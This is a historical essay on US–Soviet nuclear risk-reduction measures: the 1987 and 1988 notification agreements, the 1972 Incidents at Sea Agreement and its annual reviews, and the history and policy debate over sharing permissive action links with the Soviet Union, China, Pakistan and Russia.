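### The agreements of 1985 to 1988

In June 1985, the two governments signed a common understanding on the 1971 agreement and another on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms ‘Understandings’*, they signed them at a session of the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body set up in 1972 to review how both sides were implementing the SALT agreements. So although Article 7 had created no forum, the parties could use one that already met regularly.

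An American official told reporters that the understandings "break no new ground". He said the two sides had clarified some terms in the missile-defense treaty, but the newspaper account does not include the terms of the understanding on nuclear accidents. The account is stronger evidence that the governments were still using the 1971 agreement than that they had strengthened it.

The next step was to create permanent offices. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner had urged the executive branch to set up centers to reduce nuclear risk, and in November 1985 President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to have experts explore the idea. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), each government opened a center in its own capital, and both began operating on 1 April 1988. The American center was in the State Department,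 and the Moscow center later became part of the Russian Ministry of Defense.

The centers' main job was to send routine notices that the two governments owed each other under various agreements, which left the hotline free for the leaders. They were not supposed to manage crises. They exchanged encrypted faxes by satellite, and each embassy delivered the encryption keys, much as it had delivered the hotline's paper tapes. The United States supplied the equipment, including the encryption devices, and the Soviet Union paid for it. Representatives of the two centers had to meet at least once a year.

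Protocol I to the 1987 agreement originally required only missile-launch notices under Article 4 of the Accidents Measures Agreement and launch notices under the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It did not cover notices about accidents and unidentified objects under Articles 2 and 3 of the Accidents Measures Agreement. Article 6 of that agreement still directed urgent ones primarily to the hotline.

As Russian Life's *ICBM Launch Agreement* (2009) explains, the Incidents at Sea Agreement filled only part of the gap that Article 4 had left in launch notices. It covered launches into international waters, but the warnings to ships and aircraft didn't have to mention a missile. SALT II, a 1979 treaty that never entered into force, would have covered some additional launches of land-based missiles but none from submarines.

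In 1982, Reagan proposed prior notice of every long-range missile launch. American and Soviet negotiators then drafted similar procedures for a future strategic arms treaty. In May 1988, the United States suggested signing the procedures as a separate agreement, and the Soviet Union agreed. The resulting agreement requires notice of every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or submarine-launched ballistic missile, regardless of direction.

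The notice must arrive at least 24 hours ahead and give the planned date, launch area and impact area. It stays valid for four days, so a government whose test is delayed by a day or two doesn't have to send another. For a submarine launch, the notice only has to name a sea, a bay or a quarter of an ocean, so the other side learns that the launch is a planned test without learning exactly where the submarine is. The notifying government also decides how large an impact area to announce.

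Unlike the 1971 agreement, the 1987 and 1988 agreements each allow either party to leave on twelve months' written notice.

### Notices on the public record

There is little public evidence that either government ever sent a notice under Article 2 or 3. The State Department's histories of the 1971 and 1987 agreements describe the duties and the channels but identify no accident or unidentified object that one side reported to the other. They list Article 4 notices among the messages the centers had to carry, but give no example of one.

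The governments may have sent notices that do not appear in the public record. Protocol I made the centers' communications confidential unless both parties agreed otherwise, and Article 6 allowed diplomats to deliver non-urgent messages. There may also have been few events serious enough to require a notice. But without documented cases, nobody can show that the promise to report accidents changed what either government did when one happened.

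### Symbolism and later use

Critics can reasonably call the 1971 agreement symbolic. It left every weapon in place, and both governments already had strong reasons to guard their warheads and avoid an accidental war. Its most serious duties depended on the judgement of the government that would be embarrassed by reporting an accident, so a shortage of reports would be weak evidence that accidents were rare.

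Defenders reply that the agreement gave later notification systems their legal basis, which is partly true of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The 1987 agreement originally required the centers to send two kinds of message, one based on Article 4 and the other on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Without those earlier duties, the centers could have exchanged goodwill messages, but they would have had no required messages to send until the parties agreed on new duties. However, the idea for the centers came from American politicians in the 1980s, who might have found other uses for them.

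The claim is weaker for the 1988 launch agreement. Its preamble reaffirms the 1971 agreement, but its own articles create the duty to give notice, so that duty does not depend on the earlier text. The 1971 agreement was more of a first draft. It established that one rival could owe the other a warning before firing a missile, and in 1988 the two governments added a deadline, required details and extended the duty to all long-range missile launches.

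The 1987 and 1988 agreements did nothing comparable for accidents or unidentified objects. Launches were easier to regulate because a government schedules a missile test in advance, knows its rival will probably see it, and can announce it without embarrassment. The rival can then check the notice against its own sensor data. An accident is unplanned and other countries may not detect it, so a government that says nothing has a fair chance of keeping it secret.

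## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

An encounter between two warships, unlike a scheduled missile test, can turn dangerous in minutes, and the outcome depends on captains who may be thousands of miles from their capitals. By the late 1960s, American and Soviet crews were closely shadowing each other's ships, practising attacks on them and sometimes colliding with them.

### Harassment and collisions

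David Winkler, a naval historian and former US Navy officer, wrote the main history of these encounters, *Incidents at Sea* (2017), using State Department files, Navy policy papers and interviews with participants. In a review of the book, McKinney (2019) recounts that the deadliest period was the 1950s, when most of the trouble was in the air. American planes flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to find Soviet radars. Soviet forces shot some of them down, American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane in 1953, and more than a hundred airmen died.

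The riskiest flights became rarer from 1960, when satellites could do much of their work. But in July of that year an American submarine fired a Polaris missile from underwater, and the Soviet Union began to take its own navy more seriously. Soviet spy ships, which looked like fishing trawlers, followed American aircraft carriers and often got in their way. These ships were unarmed, so a collision with one was unlikely to start a battle. Later in the decade, Soviet warships also began following and obstructing the carriers.

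In May 1967, the carrier USS *Hornet* was practising submarine hunting with the Japanese navy in the Sea of Japan. Soviet ships tried to break through the destroyers around it. On 10 May, a Soviet destroyer collided with the USS *Walker*. Joe Kuhar, a crewman on the nearby destroyer *Taylor*, recalls in *The Walker Incident* that the *Walker* and a different Soviet ship collided the next day.

Some details remain uncertain. Kuhar remembered structural damage to the *Walker*, while *The Walker Incident*, a page on a website about his ship, USS *Taylor*, reports negligible damage and no casualties. Most accounts call the first Soviet destroyer the *Besslednyi*, but Streifer and Sabitov (2020), in *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision*, argue that it was the *Veskii*, based on a 2005 Vladivostok newspaper article in which the Soviet commander described the collision.

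On 25 May 1968, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes by the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing everyone aboard. Pedrozo's *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) opens with this crash, though it misdates the *Walker* collisions to the same month. The crash illustrates the danger Schelling had described, because a Soviet officer who knew only that a bomber had disappeared beside an American carrier might well have concluded that the Americans had shot it down.

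### Four years to an agreement

The United States proposed talks on safety at sea in March 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in November 1970. Collisions continued during this period. William D. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* mentions one in April 1970 and another in October 1971, the month the talks opened in Moscow.

The Soviets' reasons for eventually agreeing to talks are less clear than the Americans' reasons for wanting them. McKinney reports that the Soviets apparently feared their young and inexperienced officers might rashly start a superpower confrontation. That is plausible, but he also criticises Winkler's history for using almost no Russian sources, so this explanation is largely an American view of Soviet motives.

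John Warner, then under secretary of the navy, led the American delegation. The first round went well for him, partly because the Soviets agreed to put off discussing encounters between aircraft, which he had no authority to discuss. Sonnenfeldt (1971), a member of Henry Kissinger's staff, sent Kissinger a memorandum, *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, relaying Warner's warning that Moscow would expect some movement on aircraft before it gave final approval. Sonnenfeldt favored a more formal understanding but wanted the American position to protect the country's "operational and intelligence interests".

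A week later, Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered a study for the second round. The study had to cover American military aircraft flying near Soviet aircraft and ships, and consider whether an agreement should be between the two navies or the two governments.

The talks also benefited from good timing. During the week of the first round, the two governments announced that President Nixon would visit the Soviet Union the following May. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Winkler quotes Herbert Okun, deputy head of the American delegation: "Baby, we have a deal here". Okun reasoned that leaders at a summit want something to sign.

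The delegations finished in Washington in May 1972, days before Nixon left for the Moscow summit. On 25 May in Moscow, Warner, by then secretary of the navy, signed the agreement with Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, the head of the Soviet navy. The negotiation took only two sessions of nine days each, which Smith attributes to practical discussion between naval staffs who avoided political attention. The naval officers probably made the talks easier, but the summit gave them a deadline, and without it the argument over aircraft might have gone on longer.

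Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, is more sceptical. In the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition*, he argues that both governments cared most about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other strategic and tactical aims, and that the agreement changed the form of their confrontation without easing the tension. Sonnenfeldt's memorandum supports him on the motives. Still, a change in form could matter a great deal if it prevented collisions between the two hostile navies.

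### Rules for captains and pilots

Article II requires ship commanders to observe the letter and spirit of the international collision regulations, the "rules of the road" for all shipping. The navies therefore did not have to invent new rules for how ships pass each other. Governments adopted the current version of those regulations slightly later, in October 1972, and it took effect in 1977.

The ordinary rules did not prevent deliberate harassment. Under the crossing rule, which Russia Matters summarizes, a ship must keep out of the way of another ship on its starboard side. A Soviet destroyer could therefore approach a carrier from starboard and claim the right of way. A carrier launching planes needed to hold a steady course into the wind, and a turn could ruin the operation. Articles III and IV address this sort of behavior directly.

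| Practice | What the agreement requires |
|---|---|
| Following a ship closely to watch it | Keep far enough away to avoid a risk of collision, and do not embarrass or endanger the ship under surveillance |
| Cutting into a group of warships | Avoid manoeuvres that would hinder the formation |
| Getting in the way of a ship that is launching aircraft or refuelling | Stay well clear and do not hinder its movements |
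| Practising an attack on the other side | Do not simulate attacks on its ships or aircraft |
| Shining lights or firing objects at a passing ship | Do not illuminate its bridge or launch anything toward it |
| Buzzing a ship from the air | Approach with caution, perform no aerobatics overhead and drop nothing hazardous nearby |

Formations must also avoid manoeuvring in busy shipping lanes with internationally recognized traffic schemes. Ships exercising with a submerged submarine must display a signal to warn others that it is there.

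The agreement requires recognized international signals, or others that the two sides agree on, so that captains can tell each other what they are about to do. In the first year, the navies worked out their own signalling system for this purpose. The US–China maritime agreement of 1998 did not include a comparable system. The 1972 agreement also requires warning of dangerous activities on the high seas, normally three to five days ahead, according to a summary by the Federation of American Scientists.

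Some of these rules are easier to judge than others. Shining a searchlight at a ship's bridge is clearly a violation, but two honest officers may disagree about whether a trailing ship is far enough away. The agreement has no court or inspectors, so the navies have to resolve such disputes themselves.

### Complaints between navies

If a captain thinks the other side has broken the rules, his navy can complain through the naval attaché, the officer who represents its navy at an embassy. The two sides also meet every year, alternating between Washington and Moscow, to review the incidents.

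The two sides kept their discussions at the annual reviews private. The office of the US Navy's top admiral had a stamp reading "FOR US-USSR EYES ONLY" for papers it planned to discuss there. Peter Schoette, an American diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s, recalled that a Soviet admiral admitted one of his pilots had violated the agreement and promised to punish him. The admiral probably would not have said this in public. Winkler considers the attaché channel and the annual meetings essential to the agreement's durability.

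The first review opened in Washington on 14 May 1973. Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel had told his American colleagues not to try to learn any secrets and to be completely honest with the Russians. An airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. In *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), Weinel recalls telling his Soviet counterpart, Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people that Weinel was an honest man.

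That meeting produced a protocol on nonmilitary ships, signed on 22 May 1973. Winkler describes it as extending the agreement to merchant ships, but the FAS summary and Pedrozo describe a narrower promise not to simulate attacks on the other side's nonmilitary vessels. On this narrower reading, the protocol did not give those vessels every protection that warships had.

### Distances and submarines

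The agreement sets no minimum distance between ships or aircraft. The Soviets wanted one, but the US Navy refused, insisting that crews follow the rules of the road instead. In another article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Moss, a historian at the US Naval War College, writes that the agreement was possible only because the Soviets gave way, on the promise that the two sides could return to the question. They still hadn't settled it when he wrote the article, 45 years after the signing.

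A fixed limit, such as 500 yards, would have been easier to check than "stay well clear", especially for a pilot with seconds to decide. But the right distance depends on speed, weather and what the ships are doing. A captain could also treat the limit as permission to come right up to it, or use it to keep a surveillance ship out of a useful position. Sonnenfeldt wanted to protect intelligence interests, so the risk to surveillance may have mattered to Washington, though the Navy's stated objection concerned the rules of the road.

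Moss thinks the case for fixed distances has grown stronger. Radar and satellite navigation make distance easy to measure, and modern sensors reduce the need to get close. American rules also require a captain to defend his ship against demonstrated hostile intent, so he may have to decide whether a low, fast aircraft is showing off or attacking. In 2016, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet was still complaining that the agreement did not specify how close the two sides could come.

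The Soviets got part of what they wanted on aircraft. The final text requires pilots to be careful around the other side's aircraft and ships and bans mock attacks on both, but again sets no minimum distance.

The agreement also has no rules for encounters between two submerged submarines. One likely reason is that submarines depend on staying hidden, and American crews wanted to follow Soviet missile submarines undetected. A distance rule would be hard to apply if one crew did not know the other was there, and reporting a close encounter could reveal that one submarine had been following the other. For the Soviets, being followed threatened the missile submarines they relied on for retaliation.

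The omission left a real danger. In February 1992, twenty years after the agreement, the USS *Baton Rouge* and a Russian submarine collided in the Barents Sea. Brooks, an American ambassador and former submarine commander, discusses a Russian analyst's concern that the collision showed the United States could still trail Russian missile submarines. Such trailing was still a sensitive subject. (Brooks's article misprints the year of the collision as 1982.)

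### Did incidents decline?

The most specific published count comes from Pedrozo, who writes that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years of the agreement taking effect. He takes the figure from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral. He does not define an incident, so a minor breach of the signalling rules may count as much as a collision. He also does not give annual totals, so readers cannot tell whether 100 was typical or came from an unusually bad year.

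Other accounts also report a decline but don't give a comparable series of counts. Winkler finds a substantial drop over the first decade, and John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. Bogart's *Incidents at Sea*, another review of Winkler's book, mentions a list of some 250 adversarial encounters. Such a list helps researchers find cases, but it can't show how often encounters became adversarial without a count of those that didn't.

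To see why this matters, let *E* be the number of times the two sides' ships and aircraft meet in a year, and *r* the share of meetings that end in an incident. The number of incidents is then

*N* = *E* × *r*.

Suppose the number of incidents, *N*, falls from 100 to 40. If the number of encounters, *E*, halved over the same period, the number of incidents per encounter, *r*, fell by only 20%, and most of the improvement came from the two sides meeting less often. If *E* rose by half, *r* fell by about 73%, and the crews became much more careful than the 60% drop in incidents suggests.

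Either is possible. Moss, drawing on Winkler, blames the incidents of the 1960s partly on the Vietnam War, which brought American and Soviet ships close together, so the end of American involvement in 1973 could have reduced *E*. The growth of the Soviet navy would tend to increase *E*. Détente, the easing of tension that produced the 1972 summit, may also have made captains on both sides less aggressive even without new rules. The navies had also begun to handle complaints in private, so a count based on newspaper reports would have fallen even if behavior had not improved.

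The Arab–Israeli war of October 1973 is somewhat better evidence. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean to support opposing sides, yet Pedrozo reports no serious incidents, which a calm sea or friendly relations cannot explain. However, both navies had a strong reason to avoid a fight even without the agreement, and Pedrozo gives it only part of the credit.

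The most persuasive evidence comes from complaints that led to changes. In 1983, Lehman told reporters that when a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next annual review, "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters approached their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Soviet records might differ from this American official's account, but he admitted that his own side had needed to change too. Winkler (2022) includes the account in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

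### Reviews after Afghanistan

The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 put the review system at risk. In April 1980, the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to observe a Soviet anti-submarine exercise in the Barents Sea. The United States accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days, and two more incidents followed before the end of the month.

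Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing the review due in Moscow on 12 May. M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against it. He thought the Soviets might claim that the Americans had breached the agreement and that the two sides would have to renegotiate it. The review was also the proper place to complain about the *Harlan County*, so cancelling it because of Soviet violations would have meant losing the best chance to address them. The meeting went ahead.

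The Americans showed their displeasure at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by cutting the annual review meeting from ten days to five and refusing the usual entertainment outside Moscow. Their hosts were rather hurt, and kept pointing out that the Soviet navy had not invaded Afghanistan.

The next year, the Reagan administration had to decide whether to continue the talks. The State Department advised that the agreement served American interests and that the reviews had taken place every year "without fail", according to memoranda in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Navy* file. Dennis Blair, who had attended one of the reviews, advised that the Soviets valued the talks more than the Americans did, as "a membership badge in the superpower navy club", and described them as the only standing channel between the two navies. The administration kept both the talks and the restrictions.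 The Soviet visitors, who had toured New York and Newport in 1979, saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia in 1981.

A harder test followed on 1 September 1983, when the Soviets shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007 near Sakhalin Island. Soviet ships then interfered with American and Japanese vessels trying to recover the wreckage. The United States protested through the agreement's channel. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets that if the agreement meant anything they should "cut it out", and said they stopped. At the 1984 review, American officers found their counterparts unusually eager to restore confidence.

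Politics sometimes disrupted the meetings. In 1985, after Major Arthur Nicholson, an American officer, was killed in East Germany, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger postponed the May review until November. Moss describes longer interruptions later, though the Americans and Russians met again in July 2017. Dangerous flights also continued. In April 2016, Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. In 2023, Winkler described the agreement as still in place.

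### The 1988 Black Sea bumping

The agreement covers only the high seas. Closer to shore, the two governments disagreed about innocent passage, the right of a foreign ship to sail through a country's territorial waters as long as it does nothing threatening. The United States wanted to exercise this right near the Crimean coast, where the Soviet Union had a major naval base at Sevastopol. The Soviet government regarded such voyages as a provocation.

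In 1979, President Carter began a more assertive program of voyages to challenge maritime claims that the United States did not accept. Two American warships passed near Sevastopol in 1986. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), Soviet ships warned them as they approached, and the Soviet foreign ministry later protested. When the Americans returned on 12 February 1988, Soviet warships rammed both ships. The frigate *Bezzavetnyy* came alongside the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and pushed against its side to force it away.

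Pedrozo mentions this among the problems under the agreement, but better rules for captains would hardly have prevented it. The American crews were carrying out their government's policy, and the Soviet ships were trying to make them leave. Each side knew what the other was doing, but they disagreed about whether the Americans had a right to be there.

The review system was still useful. At the meeting that summer, a Soviet admiral called the American voyages "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the chief American delegate, agreed and recommended that the United States back off. Mustin could say this in a private meeting without conceding the legal point, which the navies had no authority to settle.

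The two governments settled their dispute over innocent passage in September 1989 at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, with a joint interpretation of the law. The Soviet Union acknowledged the right, and in what McKinney calls an implicit exchange, the United States accepted that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right so provocatively. That year the two countries also signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which covers forces that enter the other country's territory by accident and so would not have covered the *Yorktown*, whose captain entered Soviet waters deliberately.

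## Permissive action links and the debate over sharing them

The surest protection against unauthorized nuclear use is installed on the weapon itself, unlike the rules at sea, which worked through orders to captains. In the early 1960s, American officials told the Soviets about one such protection, the permissive action link, and hoped they would copy it. Twenty years later, other American officials turned down a Chinese request for help with the device.

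### How the locks work

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* lists the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, among the first barriers to using the weapon before a president has given permission. It describes the PAL's purpose as keeping warheads and bombs safe in transit and storage.

A PAL stops people who have the weapon but lack the code, such as a rogue crew or a thief, from using it. It does little to protect against crashes and wiring faults, which require other safety devices.

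The first PALs were locks added to existing weapons. One kind was an electromechanical lock that had to receive a preset number before the weapon would work. A cruder kind was a combination lock that covered the socket for the plug needed to arm the bomb. As with a bicycle lock, a thief with enough time and tools may be able to remove such a lock.

In later permissive action links, the lock is built into the weapon's electronics, among components the weapon needs to detonate, so that removing it is likely to ruin the weapon. Some versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. An engineer has to know how a particular warhead works to design this kind of lock for it, so advising a rival on one means discussing the rival's warhead, the adviser's, or both.

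### American weapons in Europe

By the early 1960s, the United States had stationed nuclear weapons across Western Europe, including some for the aircraft and missiles of its NATO allies. Americans were supposed to keep control of them, but Kennedy wondered whether the arrangements "actually conformed to law". According to the National Security Archive, American officials wanted permissive action links (PALs), which locked the weapons, to prevent an ally from seizing one or "a Psychotic Attempt to Fire One". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way.

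Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to review the options. Wiesner replied on 29 May 1962 with a memorandum that distinguishes four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest. The memorandum is attached to the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

| Aim | Wiesner's assessment |
|---|---|
| Stop one deranged person | Existing safeguards already did this in part, and the locks would probably settle it |
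| Meet the legal and political requirements of American control | Outside his review |
| Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without permission in a crisis or a battle | The locks would deter this |
| Make a weapon useless to an organized group or foreign power that seized it | Not fully possible until a weapon could destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock |

He admitted that the available equipment "leaves something to be desired", but thought it good enough for a crash program. Aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get electromechanical locks. Bombs that engineers could not easily convert would get combination locks for the time being. The arming plugs for these bombs, and for shorter-range missiles and artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. He had no solution for the Davy Crockett, which he set aside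 as a special problem because the missile was very small and might be deployed far forward.

Wiesner priced five programs. The smallest, at $2.9 million, covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied aircraft on alert. The largest, at $23.4 million, covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO in Europe, including those on American carriers in European waters, and would take until August 1964. On 6 June, Kennedy chose the largest, so weapons held by American units would get locks as well as those meant for allies. It would have been easier and cheaper to treat unauthorized use as a risk only among allied forces.

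Commanders had reason to dislike the idea, because a lock might jam or the code might not reach them during a battle. Wiesner argued that the devices were too simple to make the weapons less reliable, and he called getting the code to the right place "a communication and management problem". Headquarters at any level could hold the code. If necessary, Washington could release it to the American custodian in the field, and the weapon would be as ready as before.

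The option of handing out the codes made the locks easier to accept, but it also meant that a locked weapon could be almost as exposed to unauthorized use as an unlocked one. Washington would be most tempted to hand them out in a severe crisis, when the danger of unauthorized use is also greatest. A government that learns its rival's weapons have locks therefore still knows very little about who can fire them.

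In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the NATO program the highest national priority. In August, according to the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), officials were still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put PALs on the Minuteman force, long-range missiles based in the United States.

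### What the Americans told the Soviets

The best-known disclosure came in December 1962, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, gave a public speech at an arms control symposium at the University of Michigan. He described the American locks as an example of restraint that a country could practise without waiting for a treaty. Because the speech was public, he could expect Moscow to hear about the locks.

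American scientists and officials also raised the subject with Soviet counterparts in less formal settings between 1961 and 1963. The Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met to discuss how to avoid war, were a natural place to do this because a Soviet physicist could take an idea home without his government having asked Washington for anything.

The Americans explained the purpose of the locks and the basic principle, that the weapon stays inert until a higher authority releases a code. They did not give the Soviets hardware, circuit diagrams or details of how a weapon resisted tampering. In January 2025, RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* called the episode "cooperation with the Soviet Union", which overstates how mutual it was, since the Americans provided most of the information and the Soviets promised nothing in return.

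The Americans had little to lose by telling the Soviets about permissive action links. Most American locks were still simple additions to weapons, and Wiesner's "more advanced" ones were being researched. A Soviet engineer who learned that an American bomb had a combination lock over a socket would still need physical access to the bomb. The timing was slightly awkward because American officials were recommending a device to Moscow that they had not yet decided to put on their own Minuteman missiles.

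How the Soviets used the idea is less clear. In the early years they relied largely on storing warheads apart from missiles and aircraft, under separate custodians. Western specialists, including Bruce Blair, later described a Soviet system in which crews could not launch strategic missiles without unlocking codes from the General Staff. So the Soviets eventually adopted something like PALs, at least for part of their arsenal.

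The Soviets did not necessarily get the idea from McNaughton. Their leaders had always worried about the loyalty of their officers, and their engineers could have invented a coded switch on their own. The American talks may have made the idea respectable in Moscow or sped it up by a few years, but proving this would require Soviet records linking the talks to the switches.

### The case for helping a rival

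The argument for sharing permissive action links is that a rival's mishaps endanger both sides. If a Soviet colonel had tried to fire a missile at Chicago without orders, a good Soviet lock would have protected Americans from both the missile and their own government's reaction to it.

Harold Agnew had worked on the Manhattan Project and directed the Los Alamos laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, from 1970 to 1979. In 1982 he visited Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site, as a private citizen, and came home with a Chinese request for help with permissive action links (PALs). Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, recounts that the Department of Energy refused, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought the refusal very short-sighted.

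The legal objection was weak in China's case. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons, but it counts any country that exploded one before 1967 as a nuclear-weapon state, and China had done so in October 1964. The treaty also forbids transferring weapons, or control over them, to anyone, but this is hard to read as a ban on helping China control weapons it already had. The objection is much stronger in Pakistan's case, because Pakistan first tested in 1998 and the treaty does not recognize it as a nuclear-weapon state.

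### The case against

One worry is that giving every new nuclear state expert help in securing its weapons makes building a bomb a little easier and more respectable. American officials felt this strongly about Pakistan, which they had just sanctioned for its nuclear tests. This was not a concern with the Soviet Union in 1961, because it already had an enormous arsenal and no other country was going to start a nuclear program to get advice on weapon locks.

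Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, also warned that safer weapons may lead a government to keep more of them ready. A new nuclear state that doesn't trust its officers may store its warheads in pieces, well away from the missiles. This is slow and inconvenient, but nobody can fire a weapon that isn't assembled. With good locks, the same government may feel able to deploy assembled weapons. If a lock makes each weapon ten times safer and the government then keeps twenty times as many assembled, the overall danger doubles.

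Kennedy's decision is some evidence for Feaver's point. He stopped sending weapons to Europe because he didn't trust the controls, and plans for PALs allowed the shipments to start again. The locks made a wide deployment acceptable to him. Most of the weapons were already in Europe, so the locks probably reduced the risk there on balance. For a country that keeps its warheads in storage, locks could easily increase the risk.

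Sharing can also expose weaknesses on either side. Engineers who explain how a lock resists tampering may help someone defeat it. The country that asks for help also reveals information about its own weapons, which can be used for purposes other than helping it. In 1994, Los Alamos scientists concluded from talks with Chinese colleagues that Chinese warheads apparently lacked one-point safety, the assurance that an accidental detonation of the high explosive at any single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also concluded that China hadn't yet adopted explosives that are hard to set off by accident. According to Hecker, they judged that China kept its weapons safe through careful handling.

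Recipients have their own reason to refuse a rival's lock. It might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon or reveal its location, and the recipient's engineers might never find it. Pakistani officials feared this about American devices. A promise not to cheat would hardly reassure them, because a government planning to cheat would make the same promise. The fear disappears if the recipient borrows only the idea and builds the lock itself, as the Soviets could do in the 1960s, but that is much harder with a complicated device.

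An administration that helps a rival with its nuclear weapons can expect political opposition at home. Critics can simply say that it gave nuclear technology to the enemy, and the administration has usually lost the argument by the time it explains how this technology differs from other nuclear technology.

### Jeffrey Ding's comparison

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied these decisions in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024). He asked why the United States has helped some rivals but not others with nuclear safety and security technology, even though it had an interest in preventing accidents in all of them. He used interviews and archival documents to compare four episodes.

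| Episode | What happened | Contact between weapons engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–63 | Americans passed on the idea of simple PALs | Little, and little needed |
| China, 1990–99 | No transfer of advanced warhead safety methods | Visits and workshops, under tight limits |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Advanced locks withheld, though Washington began helping with other kinds of nuclear security | Very little |
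| Russia, 1994–2007 | Detailed exchanges on warhead safety and security | Frequent and long-lasting |

Ding argues that the answer depends on how complicated the technology is. An official can describe a simple lock in a speech, and competent engineers in another country can work out the rest. Complex safety methods involve tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and cannot fully write down. For example, an engineer may know from experience which test results to distrust without being able to give a rule for it. Sharing this knowledge takes regular meetings between weapons engineers, and the two sides must trust each other enough to keep meeting.

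He compares the simple PAL to a seatbelt and the complex methods to automatic braking. A car maker can make a working copy of a seatbelt after seeing one or hearing a decent description. Automatic braking has to recognize an obstacle, judge whether the driver will react in time, and stop that particular car without causing a skid. A rival manufacturer who knows only that such systems exist would still have much to work out before it could build one.

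Ding's account explains why the United States helped some countries and not others, which the general argument for sharing does not. The danger of a rival's accident was not enough to produce cooperation, since the United States did not help all four countries. Nor was secrecy always decisive, since it held detailed talks with Russia, whose weapons were the most dangerous to it. Ding's account also explains why talk was enough in 1962 but would have been of little use to the Chinese in 1982, when the general idea of a PAL was no longer secret and they wanted the technology itself.

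### The exchange with Russia

The collaboration between American and Russian weapons laboratories is the clearest example of engineers sharing complex methods. After the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, its weapons institutes ran short of money, and American officials worried about who was guarding the warheads. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, began working directly with the Russian institutes in 1992. They started with basic physics. Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, considers that the best place to start because it builds trust.

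In December 1994, the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about the safety and security of nuclear warheads. Their engineers could then discuss problems such as how a warhead behaves in a fire, while protecting particular design secrets. Specialists who have spent years on the same problem in different countries can learn a good deal from each other. They can also learn whether their counterparts are competent and whether they exaggerate, which is hard to tell from a document.

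The two sides met as near equals. By Hecker's count, the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union 715. Russian designers already knew how to build every useful kind of warhead, so an American who let slip a design detail was unlikely to change the balance of power. The Americans also feared what would happen if they stayed away, because the Russian system was visibly in trouble. Regular meetings made the exchange possible, and they were much easier to approve because the sides were nearly equal and the Americans were worried about the Russian system.

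### American and Chinese laboratories in the 1990s

China is a more difficult case. Hecker's account is valuable because he took part in the talks with the Chinese. But he also favored more cooperation and ran the laboratory that critics later accused of leaking secrets to China, so he has an obvious interest in how this history is told. The account of the Chinese request for PALs comes from Agnew's recollections.

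Contacts began in 1978, when a Chinese scientific delegation visited Los Alamos. Yang Fujia, a nuclear physicist at Fudan University in Shanghai who turned out to have close ties to the Chinese weapons program, arranged many of the later visits. In June 1990, five Americans toured the test site at Lop Nur and several weapons institutes. The Chinese let them in despite knowing that only two were fully fledged weapons scientists and the other three were associated with intelligence analysis.

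In October 1994, Hecker took four colleagues to Mianyang, in Sichuan, the main site of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. His hosts were particularly interested in working together on safety and security features built into the weapons. The Chinese were asking for the kind of help at issue in Ding's complex cases. Hecker recommended nuclear weapons safety as one of four subjects for the first stage of cooperation.

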